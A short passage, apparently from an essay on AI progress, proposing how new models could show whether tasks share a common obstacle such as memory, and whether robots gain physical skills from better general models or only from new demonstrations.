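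New models provide another test of whether tasks share an obstacle or have separate ones. If poor memory is a shared obstacle, improving it should make scores jump even in unrelated fields the developer didn't train on, such as nursing records and event planning. If the obstacles are separate, scores should rise only where the developer added data or practice. AI should then also learn to do jobs in order of how many recorded examples of each exist, with the poorly documented ones last.

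A similar comparison applies to physical work. If a better general model makes robots more capable in unfamiliar homes without any new recordings of robots at work, then robots have been held back partly by a lack of general understanding. If each new household skill still requires thousands of new demonstrations, robots will probably learn physical tasks one at a time, long after AI can do office work.
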